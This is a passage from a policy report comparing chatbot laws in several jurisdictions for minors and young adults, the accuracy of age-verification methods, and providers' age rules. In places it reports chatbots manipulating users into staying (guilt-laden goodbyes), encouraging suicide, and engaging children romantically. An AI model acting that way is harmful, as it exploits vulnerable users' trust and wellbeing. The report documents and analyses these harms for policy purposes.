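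Where Article 47 does apply, adults get more reminders than in California. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025) requires a notice at the start of a conversation, though no more than once a day, and at least every three hours if the conversation continues. *Section 1701* requires reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts and refer the user to a crisis service. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day under *Section 1703*, but the law gives injured users no claim of their own.

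A reminder every three hours will reach few people. In the MIT and OpenAI trial, even the heaviest user averaged 28 minutes a day. Zane Shamblin's last conversation lasted over four hours and would have triggered one reminder after the opening notice. A notice would also do little for users who, like Alice Carrier, already know they are talking to software.

### California's new rules for children

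Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's second chatbot law, named after Adam Raine, in September 2026 with OpenAI's support (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). The law defines a child as anyone under 18 (GovBuddy, 2026, *SB 1119*), so from July 2027 users' rights under California's chatbot laws will change sharply when they turn 18.

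| Feature | Aged 17 | Aged 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Time | One hour per session and two hours a day, unless a parent changes the limits | No limit |
| Notifications | Off, unless a parent turns them on | No rule |
| Memory of earlier conversations | Off by default, with some exceptions | No rule |
| Romance, excessive flattery and encouragement to rely on the chatbot emotionally | Provider must take reasonable measures to prevent them | No rule |
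| Discouraging breaks, or asking for money to keep the relationship going | The same | No rule |
| Imminent risk of suicide | Notice to a linked parent or a direct connection to a helpline | Referral to a crisis service |

A 17-year-old whose account isn't linked to a parent's cannot loosen the default settings herself. The law still gives 16- and 17-year-olds slightly more freedom than younger children. They can reopen stored conversations if the chatbot doesn't use those conversations to build a lasting profile, and a provider can offer fuller memory if it has effective safeguards. The requirement that parents be able to block access altogether applies only to children under 16.

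In a credible and imminent crisis, the law allows a provider to give the child a direct connection to a helpline instead of alerting a parent. The provider has to notify a parent, if practicable, once it knows that the child has died or seriously self-harmed. Lecher describes a stricter rule, reporting that providers will have to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm.

Adam's Law deletes SB 243's special rules for known minors on January 1, 2027, but most of their replacements don't take effect until July 1. Read literally, the two laws will give a 17-year-old little more protection than an adult for those six months.

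Providers can avoid most of the new duties by excluding minors. They then only have to check ages and publish how they do so, as Eichen and Leong (2026) explain in *Adam's Law*. For a small company, turning away 16- and 17-year-olds may be cheaper than building parental controls for them. Companies with under $500 million in annual revenue are also exempt from the law's independent audits until 2032, which probably exempts most companies that specialise in companion apps.

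Adults could still benefit indirectly, because a provider that doesn't want to check ages can apply the child protections to everyone. Doing so would lose it adults who want a romantic character, so this option will appeal more to makers of study aids than of companion apps.

### New York's twelve banned features

New York's second law, Article 48, treats any user as a possible minor until the provider has checked their age. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in October 2026 (LaCasse, *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*). *S. 9051--B* (New York State Senate, 2026) covers almost any generative AI that holds a continuing conversation, except tools limited to uses such as customer service. It therefore covers ChatGPT, whether or not Article 47 does.

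The law lists 12 "unsafe" features, including claims to have emotions or a personal relationship with the user, personal opinions, flattery, unprompted questions about feelings, sexual content, and encouragement of secrecy or suicide. A provider can offer these features only if an accepted age check has shown that the user is an adult. It can take a user's word that she is 16, but not that she is 20.

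A 20-year-old who declines the age check therefore gets the same protection as a child. If she passes it, Article 48 no longer restricts the chatbot, even from encouraging suicide. The provider could still be liable for negligence, and Article 47 would still require a crisis protocol if it applied. But few adults would knowingly give up protection from a chatbot encouraging suicide in exchange for a memory feature.

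Specific rules are hard to write, and limits on chatbot memory are one example. Article 48 bars a chatbot from using health or personal information that the user gave in an earlier session or more than 12 hours before. A chatbot could no longer ask a 17-year-old about an exam she had said she was dreading days earlier. This may reduce her attachment to the chatbot, but, read literally, the article would also prevent it from taking into account a suicide plan she had described days earlier. California's law avoids this problem by exempting information needed for a child's safety.

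### Other states

Twelve states had passed companion chatbot laws by September 2026, according to *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were already in force, and those in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Iowa, Idaho, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington take effect in 2027. Tobey and colleagues find that most of the laws cover disclosure, crisis protocols, safeguards for minors and a ban on chatbots misrepresenting themselves as licensed professionals. That ban matters to adults too, since a 22-year-old may well trust a character that says it is a psychologist.

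Washington's law gives adults protections similar to those in New York's Article 47, but also lets them sue. Its rules against manipulation, including techniques that keep users talking, protect only minors. A provider could therefore break Washington law by making a 17-year-old feel guilty for saying goodbye. If the user were 18, the same message would raise only the more general question of whether it was unfair to consumers.

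Colorado's law requires providers to estimate users' ages and adopt protocols on self-harm. It also requires "technically feasible measures" to keep sexual content from minors and "reasonable measures" to prevent harm. Wilson (2026) reports in *Parent Advocates Seeking AI Chatbot Protections in Colorado* that parents campaigning for a stronger law say such wording leaves too much up to the companies.

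More laws are likely. Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 100 chatbot bills introduced in the states this year. *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) reports that technology companies have sought wording in such bills that would exempt some of their key products. Exempting general-purpose chatbots would matter most to young adults, who use them far more than companion apps.

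### Congress

Congress has concentrated on minors too. The House passed a package of children's online safety measures in June 2026, according to PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026). A Senate committee has since advanced four bills of its own on addictive design and chatbots. Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reports that several senators have called the House package "toothless", so the two chambers are some way from agreement.

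Most of the Senate's chatbot proposals would do little for an 18-year-old:

- The GUARD Act, which Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025, would ban companion chatbots for minors and require age checks. Adults would get a reminder every 30 minutes that the chatbot is not human.
- The SAFE KIDS Act, from John Curtis and Adam Schiff, would create a federal framework for children's safety, privacy and parental controls (Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026)).
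- A bill from Andy Kim and Jon Husted would require parental safeguards and bar chatbots from romantic interactions with children or encouraging them to harm themselves (News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026)).

Two other proposals go further by covering adults as well as children. The AI LEAD Act, which Dick Durbin and Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products under federal law and let injured people sue. That would settle nationally whether AI systems are products, which California's courts still dispute. Marsha Blackburn's broader AI bill would give developers a duty of care to prevent foreseeable harm to users. Neither had become law by the end of November 2026.

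State legislators also have a political reason to write laws about children. In December 2025, President Donald Trump ordered officials to prepare a federal proposal that would override many state AI laws but exempt child-safety laws. Such a proposal would be more likely to override a state law that protected adults from manipulative chatbots than one limited to people under 18.

### The Federal Trade Commission

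In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, ordered seven companies to answer questions about their companion chatbots. The companies were Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. The FTC asked how they tested for harm to children and teenagers and how they made money from engagement. It issued the orders under its power to study industries, so they did not accuse anyone of breaking the law.

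A year later, the FTC opened a wider investigation into the safety of AI systems, according to ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026) links it to growing concern about serious risks to people. It is unclear whether the investigation grew out of the 2025 study or how much it concerns companionship.

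The FTC's main power covers adults as well as minors. The law it enforces forbids deceptive practices, such as advertising a safeguard that doesn't exist. It also forbids unfair practices, which are likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the benefits don't outweigh. But under the FTC's 1980 policy statement, emotional harm alone will not usually make a practice unfair. A case about an adult's dependence on a chatbot would be easier to bring if the app had also cost her money, perhaps by selling her a subscription each time she tried to leave.

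### Does "age" in the EU AI Act include young adults?

The European Union's AI Act bans two practices that could apply to companion chatbots. Since February 2025, nobody may supply or use an AI system in the EU that:

- uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, or
- exploits vulnerabilities due to a person's age, disability or specific social or economic situation.

Both bans apply only if the system also distorts the person's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A regulator need not prove that the provider intended this effect.

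The Act does not limit "age" to childhood. The European Commission's non-binding guidelines of February 2025 apply the term to older people as well as children. Young adults are not obviously excluded, but the vulnerability has to be due to their age. A regulator would need evidence that 20-year-olds are easier to exploit than middle-aged people, and the experiments described earlier provide little. The strongest evidence may come from the small experiment on self-control under threat, but it would be weak support for a fine of up to 7% of a company's worldwide turnover.

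Other vulnerabilities may be easier to prove. Disability includes long-term mental impairments, so the ban could protect a 23-year-old with schizophrenia from a chatbot that exploited her delusions. The guidelines say that loneliness does not count as a social or economic situation, because anyone can be lonely, but that the ban on manipulation may cover chatbots that exploit it.

Manipulation is therefore the more promising ground for most young adults. An app might answer a goodbye by telling the user that her companion will be hurt if she leaves. This seems manipulative, and De Freitas and colleagues found that such replies kept people talking. But staying another minute is not a significant harm. A regulator would have to connect repeated messages to something worse, such as months of lost sleep, and no experiment has yet tested that connection.

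Since August 2026, the Act has also required providers to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious to a reasonably observant person. The duty applies to users of every age, though an app that calls itself an AI companion may be exempt.

### Italy, Britain and Australia

Italy acted against Replika under data protection law before the AI Act existed. In February 2023 its data protection authority ordered Replika's owner, Luka, to stop processing Italian users' data, citing risks to minors and emotionally vulnerable people. In April 2025 the authority fined Luka €5 million for processing data without a proper legal basis, not giving users clear enough information and not checking ages effectively. It opened a separate inquiry into how Luka trained the model.

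Only the finding on age checks was specific to minors. A 24-year-old who told Replika about her depression had the same right as a teenager to know what the company would do with that information. But data protection law addresses dependence only indirectly, since a company could explain its data practices perfectly and still sell a chatbot that discouraged her from seeing friends.

Britain's Online Safety Act was written mainly for social media and search engines, so its coverage of chatbots depends on how they work. The regulator, Ofcom, said in November 2024 that the Act applies to services where users share chatbots they have made, such as Character.AI, and to chatbots that search the web. A companion chatbot that only talks privately with its user can fall outside the Act if it has neither feature. In February 2026 the government said it would change the law to require all chatbot providers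 to deal with illegal content.

Those duties protect adults as well as children and cover offences including encouraging suicide. That offence requires intent, however, which is hard to attribute to a model. Duties concerning harmful but legal content, such as praise for extreme dieting, are owed mainly to under-18s.

Australia's rules distinguish even more clearly between minors and adults. Since March 2026, industry codes have required companion chatbots that can produce sexual or self-harm material to keep it from minors, using age checks where necessary. In October 2025, the eSafety Commissioner, who enforces the codes, ordered four companion companies, including Character Technologies and the owner of Chai, to explain how they protected children. An 18-year-old who passes the age check can generally use the same features as older adults.

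### China's rules on dependence

China regulates emotional dependence in adults more directly than any other country discussed here. Its internet regulator published draft measures on human-like AI services in December 2025, and the final measures took effect on July 15, 2026. The draft prohibited providers from designing services to replace human relationships or create dependence. It required them to assess users' emotions and degree of dependence, and to intervene if someone showed extreme emotions or signs of addiction. It also required chatbots to suggest a break after two hours of continuous use.

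The draft also required emotional companions to offer an easy way to leave and barred them from obstructing users who wanted to stop. If a user of any age explicitly threatened suicide, a human had to take over the conversation and the provider had to contact a guardian or emergency contact. Minors and older people got further protection. Minors, for example, needed a guardian's consent to use emotional companions.

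Under such rules, a 20-year-old who used her companion for eight hours a day would be the provider's concern, while most American laws would leave her to decide for herself. The drawback is surveillance, because the provider has to analyse her private conversations continually to estimate her dependence. The estimate may also be wrong. If the provider wrongly flagged 1% of 10 million healthy users, it would interrupt 100,000 people. The same measures require providers to keep out content that the government considers a threat to national security, so users have good reason to worry about who reads their chats.

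### The case for a general duty

A general statutory duty would set a standard of reasonable care instead of listing every step a provider must take. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which supports such a duty to minors, argues that companies can quietly abandon voluntary promises. It notes that large AI companies had followed only half of the general safety commitments they made to the White House in 2023. Teenagers can also move to apps with fewer safeguards, and both arguments apply equally well to 20-year-olds.

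For adults, a statute could improve on negligence law by letting a regulator act before anyone is injured. It could also settle whether a provider has to help a user in crisis, which the Nally case leaves in doubt.

Vagueness is a serious objection. The Colorado parents fear that companies will decide for themselves what is reasonable, while companies may not know whether they have complied until a jury tells them. Other industries face the same uncertainty, but a climbing gym can consult established standards for inspecting harnesses, and chatbot providers have few equivalents. A duty to respond safely to a suicide plan would be fairly clear, but a duty to prevent emotional dependence would be much less so because doctors have not agreed on what dependence is. More detailed laws, such as New York's memory rule, have their own problems.

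The First Amendment could also limit what American legislators can require. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that made websites assess and reduce the risk of children seeing harmful material. The court said the requirement probably violated the First Amendment because it pressed companies to censor lawful speech. A similar duty to adults would be even harder to defend. In Britain, the government dropped planned duties over legal content harmful to adults in November 2022, after critics said the plan threatened free speech. Duties to state facts, such as that a chatbot is not human, are easier to defend legally, as are duties about features other than the words of a conversation, such as notifications.

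Opponents also point to the burden of compliance. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, warns that a patchwork of state laws would complicate compliance without protecting children well. She prefers transparency, parental controls and safeguards aimed at documented harms. A business coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce complained that Adam's Law overlapped with SB 243 (CalChamber's *CalChmaber Led Coalition Letter on CA SB 1119* (2026)). The coalition said SB 243 would not take effect until July 2027, but only the law's reporting duty starts then.

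A single federal duty could reduce the patchwork of state laws only if it replaced them, including any that were stronger. Parental controls, Ambrose's preferred tool, would not help a 20-year-old. The added cost of protecting adults depends on the duty. Limiting everyone to two hours a day would drive away paying customers. Testing how a chatbot responds to a suicidal 20-year-old should cost much less, because SB 243 already requires a crisis protocol that covers such users, and Adam's Law will require providers that admit minors to assess the risks to a 17-year-old.

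## How well can a service tell whether a user is over 18?

Rules that change at 18 work only if the provider can tell a 17-year-old from an 18-year-old, but the methods that are easiest for users are the least reliable. Any form of age assurance can misclassify a minor as an adult or an adult as a minor. The second error mainly affects young adults, because they look and behave most like minors.

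| Method | How it works | How minors get through | Which adults it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-declaration | The user enters a date of birth | They enter an earlier year | Almost none |
| Identity document | Software reads the date of birth and compares the photo with a selfie | They borrow or forge a document | People who have no document or won't upload one |
| Age estimation | Software estimates age from a face | They look older, or show the camera another face | People who look young |
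| Age prediction | Software infers age from how someone uses an account | They use an adult's account, or the software misses the signs | People whose use resembles a teenager's |
| Device or app-store signal | The phone or store passes an age band to the app | They gave a false age when setting up the phone | People whose account has the wrong age |

### Stated ages and documents

Self-declaration is quick and private, but it depends on users telling the truth. Ofcom, the British regulator, reported in 2024 that 22% of children aged 8 to 17 claimed to be 18 or over on social media.

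A passport or driving licence gives an exact date of birth, so a document check can tell whether someone turned 18 yesterday or will turn 18 tomorrow. But the document may be forged or belong to someone else. Comparing its photo with a live selfie makes it harder to use a borrowed document, though a 16-year-old who looks like his older brother may still pass.

Some adults have no suitable document, and young adults are especially likely to lack the most common one, a driving licence. In the United States, about 60% of 18-year-olds have a licence, compared with about 90% of people in their forties. Many people without a licence have a passport or a state identity card, but getting one takes time and usually money.

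### How age estimation works near 18

Developers train age estimation software on photographs of people whose ages are known. The software then estimates a new person's age from a picture of their face, and the service can delete the picture afterward. Unlike face recognition, age estimation doesn't need to identify the person.

A simple example shows why 18 is a difficult cut-off. Suppose, for illustration, that the software's age estimates are right on average and its errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3.5 years. The software will judge a 20-year-old to be under 18 if its estimate is more than two years too low. Two years is 0.57 standard deviations (2 ÷ 3.5), so this will happen 28% of the time. A 17-year-old will pass if the estimate is at least one year too high, which will happen 39% of the time.

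A service can let fewer minors through by raising the cut-off. British shops do this with alcohol under the Challenge 25 policy, asking anyone who looks under 25 for identification. The table applies the same assumptions to both cut-offs.

| Exact age | Estimated under 18 | Estimated under 25 |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 72% | 99% |
| 17 | 61% | 99% |
| 18 | 50% | 98% |
| 20 | 28% | 92% |
| 22 | 13% | 80% |
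| 25 | 2% | 50% |
| 30 | Less than 0.1% | 8% |
| 40 | Almost none | Almost none |

With the cut-off at 25, only about 1% of 17-year-olds pass, but 92% of 20-year-olds have to provide more evidence, while 40-year-olds almost never do. The extra checks used to keep minors out therefore fall mostly on young adults.

### Error rates in practice

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the main independent test of this software. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024) tested algorithms from many companies on about 11 million official photographs, and its August 2025 update covers 33 algorithms. The table below includes the algorithms that let the fewest and the most 17-year-olds through at a cut-off of 25, and the one in the middle (Ondato's). Its figures are based on photographs from US immigration offices and give equal weight to both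 sexes and six regions of birth.

| Algorithm | 17-year-olds estimated at 25 or over | 20-year-olds estimated under 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Idemia 002 | 1.9% | 90% |
| Regula 000 | 2.4% | 88% |
| Yoti 003 | 6.7% | 76% |
| Ondato 001 | 7.8% | 75% |
| AIlu 001 | 52% | 28% |
| The assumed error of 3.5 years | 1.6% | 90% |

The last row differs slightly from the worked example because people NIST records as 17 are about 17 and a half on average. With that adjustment, the example comes close to the best algorithm in the 2025 results. The typical algorithm let through about four times as many 17-year-olds as Idemia's.

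Idemia's results also imply that young adults would have to provide further evidence of their age much more often than older adults. If equal numbers of people of every age from 18 to 71 used a service with a cut-off of 25, about 14% of them would need to provide it, compared with 90% of the 20-year-olds. Lowering the cut-off to 22 would reduce the overall share to 8.5%, but the share of minors who passed would rise from 0.3% to 1.5%. The figures for minors are averages across ages 13 to 17 that give more weight to the older ones.

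The best software may have improved a little since then. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports that by May 2026, an algorithm from Dermalog had the lowest false positive rate at a cut-off of 25, at 1.7%. That figure is accurate to within one percentage point, so it may be no better than Idemia's 1.9%. One of Dermalog's earlier algorithms let through 15% of 17-year-olds, so the company has improved a lot if the measure is the same.

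Patrick Grother, who leads NIST's testing of age estimation software, said in 2024 that age estimation is potentially as effective as checking the date of birth on an identity document, according to Biometric Update's *Biometric age estimation graduates with high marks from NIST, ACCS*. That may be true for a 45-year-old entering an adult site, but estimation is much less effective for a 19-year-old. A genuine document shows that she is over 18, whereas after an age estimate she usually has to provide a document anyway.

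### Sex, skin tone and photo quality

Of the 33 algorithms, 30 wrongly passed a larger share of girls than boys aged 14 to 17 when the cut-off was 25. Yoti's newest algorithm in the 2025 results passed 5.6% of the girls and 0.8% of the boys.

NIST uses region of birth as a rough proxy for ethnicity and does not measure skin tone, so its results can show that an algorithm works worse for people from one region but not whether skin tone is the reason. For example, one of Innovatrics' algorithms judged 17% of 17-year-old girls born in East Africa to be 25 or over, compared with 2% of those born in Eastern Europe and 1.4% of those born in East Asia. Regula's figures for the same three groups were 7%, 2% and 1.3%. The algorithms' rankings also change from group to group, so a provider with users in Kenya and Poland could not choose one from the overall average alone.

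Accuracy also depends on photo quality. NIST also uses webcam photographs that border officers take, which it says often have poor lighting or show the head at an angle. For people aged 18 to 24, the average error of Yoti's algorithm rose from 3.3 years on the immigration-office pictures to 4.3 on the border ones, and Regula's rose from 2.2 to 2.6. A selfie that a student takes in her bedroom at night is probably more like the border photographs.

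Age estimates for the same face can change within a minute. Hanaoka and colleagues ran the algorithms on a one-minute video of Grother, and the estimates changed when he talked, smiled, frowned or took off his glasses. A minor who is rejected therefore has a reason to try again. If a 17-year-old had a 1.9% chance of passing on each attempt and the attempts were independent, the chance of passing at least once in five attempts would be about 9%. The real increase should be smaller, because someone who looks young in one selfie usually looks young in the next.

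NIST's figures exclude deception, such as wearing make-up or showing a picture of someone else. When Britain's age checks began in July 2025, some people got past Discord's face check by pointing the camera at a character in a video game. Providers can add software that looks for signs of a live person, but NIST's error rates don't measure how well it works.

### OpenAI's age prediction

OpenAI began using age prediction in ChatGPT in January 2026. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), the software estimates whether a user is under 18 from how long the account has existed, the times of day the user is active, patterns of use and the user's stated age. The company's help page also lists general topics of conversation. If the software has too little information or its estimate is uncertain, ChatGPT applies the under-18 settings.

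If a service infers age from account activity, most adults don't have to do anything, and the service can catch a minor who entered a false date of birth. But a first-year university student may ask about coursework, stay up late and have a new account, and so may a 17-year-old, because these signs don't change abruptly at 18.

OpenAI did not publish an error rate when it introduced the system. According to Sherwood News, the Wall Street Journal reported in March 2026 that the system had classified minors as adults about 12% of the time. The Decoder puts the number of weekly ChatGPT users under 18 at roughly 100 million. If the error rate applied to all of them, ChatGPT would treat about 12 million minors as adults. The true number could be lower because many minors give their real age when they sign up, and OpenAI may have improved the system since.

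The share of adults the software mistakes for minors matters more to young adults, and OpenAI has not disclosed it. Even a low rate would affect many people, because ChatGPT has far more adult users than minors. If it had 900 million adult users and 100 million minors, and the software wrongly flagged 5% of the adults and caught 88% of the minors, it would place 45 million adults and 88 million minors in the teen version. About a third of that version's users would then be adults. Most of the 45 million would probably be young, although OpenAI has published no breakdown by age.

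After ChatGPT's age-detection feature launched, it mistook some adults for minors. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that these users were frustrated, and that they worried proving their age would invade their privacy. Such complaints show that the mistake happens but not how often.

*ChatGPT for Teens*, published by the Youth AI Safety Institute in autumn 2026, reports the best independent test of the opposite mistake, treating a minor as an adult. Testers created several accounts with a stated age of 19 and then wrote as young adolescents. Over seven days they sent about 1,000 messages about middle-school homework, summer camps and puberty, and some said outright that they were 13. ChatGPT sometimes correctly gave the user's age as 13 in its replies, but no account was moved to the teen version and no tester had to prove their age.

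The week-long test may have been too short for software that relies on how people use an account over time, and the testers may have typed or behaved like adults in ways that outweighed what they wrote. The result therefore does not contradict the 12% figure, which presumably comes from a different and larger set of accounts. But a plain statement that the user is 13 should have been easy to act on. In a negligence case, a plaintiff could use such a message to argue that the provider had reason to doubt the age on the account.

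### How an adult can correct a mistake

According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, if a new prediction moves an adult into the teen version, her account stays open and she gets an email and a prompt to verify her age with Persona, an outside company. Depending on the country, Persona asks for a live selfie, a government document or both. If it confirms that she is 18 or over, the restrictions end and OpenAI stops running age prediction on her account.

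The selfie check may also misjudge a 20-year-old as under 18. OpenAI says it receives either a date of birth or an age prediction from Persona, which suggests that Persona can estimate age from the selfie alone. An adult who looks 17 would then need to show a document. When OpenAI launched the system, it promised that misclassified adults would "always" have a quick way to restore full access. By November 2026, its help page said that the availability of verification varied by account, but also that adults could verify at any time if a new prediction had placed them in the under-18 experience.

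### Signals from phones and app stores

Apple and Google already know, or have asked, how old many of their users are, and both now let apps request a user's age range. A chatbot could use that age range instead of running its own check. The user would prove her age once, if at all, and the chatbot's provider would never see her identity document.

The signal's accuracy depends on the information behind it. If a parent set up a girl's phone as a child's account when she was 11, she can't easily claim to be an adult at 17. If she bought the phone herself and typed in a false birthday, the signal just repeats it. On a shared tablet, a minor can be mistaken for an adult, or an adult for a minor. The service may get no signal from people who open the chatbot in a web browser.

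### Privacy, breaches and evasion

In *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*, Sam Altman (2025) calls asking for identification "a privacy compromise for adults" but thinks it is worthwhile. The compromise may be greater with a chatbot than with an online wine shop, because people tell chatbots about their illnesses, sexuality and suicidal thoughts. Adults who have used a false name for these conversations may not want them linked to their passport.

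OpenAI limits this risk by having Persona hold the documents. OpenAI says that it never receives users' selfies or documents and that Persona deletes each one within seven days. Deletion reduces how much a thief could steal at any one time, but users have to trust that Persona does it.

In 2025, attackers breached a customer-service system that an outside company ran for Discord, and Discord said that about 70,000 users' identity documents might have been exposed. Many of these users had sent their documents to appeal a decision about their age. An appeal process for adults misjudged as minors can therefore create a collection of the identity documents that age estimation was meant to make unnecessary.

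Age prediction avoids collecting documents, but it intrudes on privacy because the provider has to analyse every user's activity to find the minors. Adults who dislike this can prove their age instead, but they then have to disclose other information. Digital identity wallets are a better compromise. A government or bank checks a person's age once, and the wallet then confirms to a service that the person is over 18 without revealing their name or date of birth. The European Commission published a design for such an app in July 2025. The design still excludes people who lack a suitable phone or the documents needed for the initial check.

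Some minors also get around strict checks. A virtual private network (VPN) can make a British user appear to be in a country with no age checks, and demand for VPNs jumped when Britain's rules took effect. A 16-year-old can also borrow a parent's account, or download an open-weight model that runs on his own computer, where no provider can check his age. Age checks are still useful because many teenagers won't take the trouble to evade them, but those who do may include the users most attached to a companion.

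### Age checks and the First Amendment

In the United States, laws that require age checks must also comply with the First Amendment. In Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires websites to check visitors' ages if more than a third of their content is sexual material harmful to minors. The central question was how strict a test the Court should apply to the law. Under strict scrutiny, a state must show that its law is the least restrictive way to meet a compelling need. Under intermediate scrutiny, the law must serve an important interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary.

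The court chose intermediate scrutiny by six votes to three. Justice Clarence Thomas reasoned that states may keep such material from minors, that this power includes requiring proof of age, and that the burden on adults is incidental. Justice Elena Kagan dissented, arguing that adults have a constitutional right to see the material, so a law that makes them identify themselves first should face strict scrutiny.

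The ruling supports state age checks for explicit sexual role-play, but it gives much less support to checks for an entire general-purpose chatbot, since most of what people discuss with one is lawful for minors too. New York's list of restricted features, for example, includes flattery and personal opinions, which are not obscene even for minors. The state could answer that it is regulating how a product works rather than what anyone may read, an argument that has had mixed success in the injury suits.

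Later rulings on age checks for other services have been mixed. In August 2025 the Supreme Court let Mississippi enforce age checks on social media while a challenge continued, although Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that the law was probably unconstitutional. That December, a federal judge in Texas blocked a law that would have made app stores check every user's age. He compared it to requiring bookshops to check every customer's age at the door. No appeals court appears to have ruled on age checks for chatbots, and the broadest state laws on such checks have yet to take effect.

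### Could a service identify people aged 18 to 25?

A provider that wanted to treat young adults as a separate group would need to find two age boundaries instead of one, and age estimation is poorly suited to this. With the same assumed error of 3.5 years, the software would place only about 65% of people aged 18 to 25 in the right band. It would also place 38% of people who had just turned 17, and 38% of those who had just turned 27, in that band. If a service had equal numbers of users of every age, about a third of the people it placed in the band would not belong there.

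Nobody has published a test of how well age prediction separates younger adults from older ones. OpenAI's system tries only to separate minors from adults. The upper boundary of young adulthood may be especially hard to detect, because little about a person's life changes at 26.

Device signals are accurate enough to identify young adults, but they don't put them in a separate category. A California law signed in October 2025 will require operating systems to tell apps which of four age bands a user is in, starting in January 2027, and the highest band is 18 and over. Legislators could add a band for 18 to 25, and a digital wallet could confirm that someone is in that band as easily as it confirms that they are an adult. Either change would reveal slightly more about every adult who used it.

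The date of birth users enter at sign-up is the only information most providers already have about a user's age band. It is easy to falsify, but a 20-year-old has little reason to lie about her age unless the provider gives her one. If the provider only offered users in the band the chance to name a trusted contact, most 20-year-olds would probably give their real age, and a wrong classification would do little harm. If the provider limited their time or blocked romantic role-play, many would claim to be 30, and the provider would need documents from every adult to stop them.

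## What do chatbots do differently for minors and adults, and does it work?

Most providers have different rules for minors and adults, although they cannot check ages reliably. Some admit teenagers but limit what the chatbot does with them, while others exclude minors. Providers' policies usually put everyone aged 18 or over in one group, so an 18-year-old gets the same chatbot as a 50-year-old.

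| Provider | Minors | Adults |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (ChatGPT) | From 13, in a restricted teen version | Non-explicit romantic role-play; an optional trusted contact |
| Anthropic (Claude) | Excluded | No explicit sexual content |
| Google (Gemini) | From 13, or younger on an account that a parent manages, with stricter filters | No explicit sexual content |
| Meta (Meta AI) | From 13, but Meta suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters in January 2026 | AI characters, including romantic ones |
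| xAI (Grok) | From 13 with a parent's permission; optional Kids Mode | Flirtatious companions and sexual content |
| Character.AI | From 13, but no open-ended chat since November 2025 | Open-ended chat, without explicit sex |
| Replika | Excluded | Romantic companions for paying subscribers |

Anthropic allows only adults to use Claude, so it doesn't need a teen version. If a user mentions in a chat that she is under 18, software flags the account for review, and Anthropic closes it if the reviewers agree. Axios' *Chatbots pose unique risks to teens* (2024) reports that Common Sense Media rated Claude "minimal risk" that year, even though Anthropic does not design it for minors. But a 17-year-old who enters a false date of birth gets the full adult version of Claude or Replika until something reveals her age.

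Meta's rules have changed the most. In August 2025, Reuters published internal guidelines that had allowed Meta's chatbots to have romantic or "sensual" conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed those passages. It then retrained the chatbots to avoid talking with teenagers about romance, self-harm and eating disorders. In January 2026, it suspended teenagers' access to AI characters while it built a version with parental controls. Teenagers could still use Meta's general assistant.

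Grok's Kids Mode works only if somebody turns it on, which a teenager looking for a flirtatious companion is unlikely to do. Common Sense Media concluded in January 2026 that Grok was not safe for teenagers.

### Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat

Character.AI went further than Meta, even though conversations with characters were its main product. On October 29, 2025, it announced that users under 18 would lose open-ended chat by November 25. Until then, it limited their chats to two hours a day and gradually lowered the limit. Teenagers could still make videos and follow interactive stories with the characters. In a story, the user mostly chooses what happens next, which makes it harder for a character to become a romantic partner or confidant.

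In 2025, before the ban, two advocacy groups, ParentsTogether Action and the Heat Initiative, had adults pose as children on Character.AI for 50 hours. They recorded 669 harmful interactions, or about one every four and a half minutes. The testers were looking for problems, so an ordinary teenager would probably have met fewer. Still, the results suggest the company's filters for teenagers were not working.

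The ban protects only the minors whom Character.AI identifies. To identify them, the company combined age prediction with checks by outside firms. A 17-year-old who passes as an adult may be worse off than before, because she gets the adult version instead of a restricted one. Teenagers who comply lose access to their characters within four weeks. Research on Replika and GPT-4o suggests that this would distress some users, but nobody appears to have published a study of the teenagers who lost access.

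### What changes in ChatGPT at 18

OpenAI has published the most detailed rules on age in its Model Spec, a public document describing how it wants its models to behave. In December 2025 it added principles for users under 18, including that the model should neither talk down to teenagers nor treat them as adults. OpenAI also asked for extra care with subjects such as self-harm, sexual role-play, disordered eating and requests to keep unsafe behaviour secret.

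OpenAI tightened these rules in August 2026, when it launched a teen version of ChatGPT. The company's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) explains that this version applies automatically to anyone who gives an age from 13 to 17 or whom its software estimates to be under 18. It uses the same app as the adult version, with different settings and instructions.

| Feature | Aged 17 | Aged 18 |
|---|---|---|
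| Romance and sex | No romantic language or first-person sexual role-play, even if it isn't explicit | Non-explicit romance |
| Fiction about suicide | Not allowed, under the policy Sam Altman announced in 2025 | Allowed, under the same policy |
| Persona | ChatGPT should not imply that it has feelings or call itself a friend unprompted | These under-18 rules do not apply |
| Memory | On by default, but a linked parent can turn it off | On by default, and only the user can turn it off |
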